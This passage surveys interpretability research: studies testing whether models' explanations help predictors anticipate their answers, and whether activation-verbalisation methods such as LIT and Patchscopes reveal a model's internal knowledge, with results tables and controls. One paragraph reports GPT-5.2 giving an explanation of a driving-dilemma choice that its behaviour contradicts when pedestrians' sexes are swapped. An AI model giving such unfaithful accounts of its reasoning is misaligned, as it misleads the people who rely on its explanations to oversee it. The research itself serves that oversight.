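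The study's 28 human participants gained much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant changed a correct prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which persuaded the participant that the model would call police work dangerous.

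The language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, although there were just two possible answers. A gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit too.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the form of an explanation can matter a great deal. Three small open models answered 1,204 questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table gives the rise in exact matches over the baseline, in percentage points.

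| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The single most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

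These effects are large for step-by-step reasoning, and a second predictor, DeepSeek-R1, gained 17.9 points from Llama's reasoning. Rewording the evidence in fluent prose removed most of the benefit, so readability doesn't explain the gains.

Such a gain can still come mostly from help with the task. In one printed example, GPT-5-mini has to predict how a model will answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, it predicted a date. With the reasoning, which notes that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact would help anyone answer the question and reveals little about this model in particular.

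Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another's answers, to measure how much of the gain was specific to a model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. Most of the reasoning's value therefore came from information about the passage and the questions. The 5.8 points that didn't transfer are better evidence that the reasoning reveals something about Llama itself.

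Mayne and colleagues ran a similar control. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors did better with the model's own explanation in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. This is a positive result, because the substitutes came from strong models and supported the same answers. But the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which model had written the explanation.

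An average gain can also hide harmful explanations. For 5% to 15% of the explanations tested, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, explained its choice in a driving dilemma by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes.

A test of explanations therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing against a run with no explanation shows how much the text helps, and comparing against a run with another model's explanation shows how much of that help is specific to the model being explained.

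### Putting a model's activations into words

The same difficulty affects methods that describe what a model represents internally. As a model reads a text, it produces activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Some researchers insert one model's activations into a second model, the *verbaliser*, and ask it questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the answers reveal anything beyond the text the first model read.

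The researchers tested two methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser and gives it the activations for every word of the input. Patchscopes needs no training and transfers the activation at a single position. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. For the baseline, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations.

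| Average accuracy over the six kinds of fact | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With Llama 3, the trained method did no better than a model that saw only the text, and with Ministral it did worse. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it produces an answer for every layer of the verbaliser and is scored correct if any answer is right. Its results were also unstable, and a rerun that processed the items in a different order averaged 0.49 with Llama 3.

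LIT never saw the text, so it must have got its information from the activations. The baseline shows that recovering the text from them would have been enough. To check whether the text could be recovered, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations. When given the activations for every word, this model reproduced the input nearly word for word. An ordinary Llama 3 given only the reconstructed text then did about as well as LIT on most of the six kinds of fact.

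A fair test therefore needs facts that the explained model knows and the verbaliser doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the explained model on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by each person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. They later taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser as well, and finally to the verbaliser alone. The table shows the published accuracy scores with Llama 3, averaged over the six attributes.

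| Facts about the invented people | Explained model knows them | Verbaliser knows them | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | Yes | No | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Shuffled | Yes | No | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Made up | Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Made up, with fewer possible answers | Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% | – |
| Made up, with fewer possible answers | No | Yes | 27% | 37% | – |

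Both methods beat the input text in the first row, but the second row is evidence that they did not do so by reading the explained model's knowledge. When the attributes no longer fitted the names, LIT's accuracy fell almost to zero. The verbaliser's answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the explained model had learned, so it was relying on its own associations with the names.

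The last row is the most informative because the explained model had never encountered these people. A faithful account of its activations would contain none of their attributes, yet both methods scored slightly higher than when the model did know the people. Some of the correct answers could be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes has many attempts at each question. But luck can't easily explain why the explained model's knowledge made no visible difference.

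The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the explained model had learned the made-up facts, but the activations they extracted may not have held those facts in an easily readable form. A simple classifier trained directly on activations from the later version, with fewer possible answers, identified the attributes only 18% to 38% of the time. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, so larger verbalisers might behave differently.

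Li and colleagues suggest another test for future work, using questions that the explained model and the verbaliser answer differently when given the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the explained model's answer when it receives the activations, the verbaliser is probably using information from them. If its answer stays the same, its description is evidence only of the verbaliser's prior knowledge.
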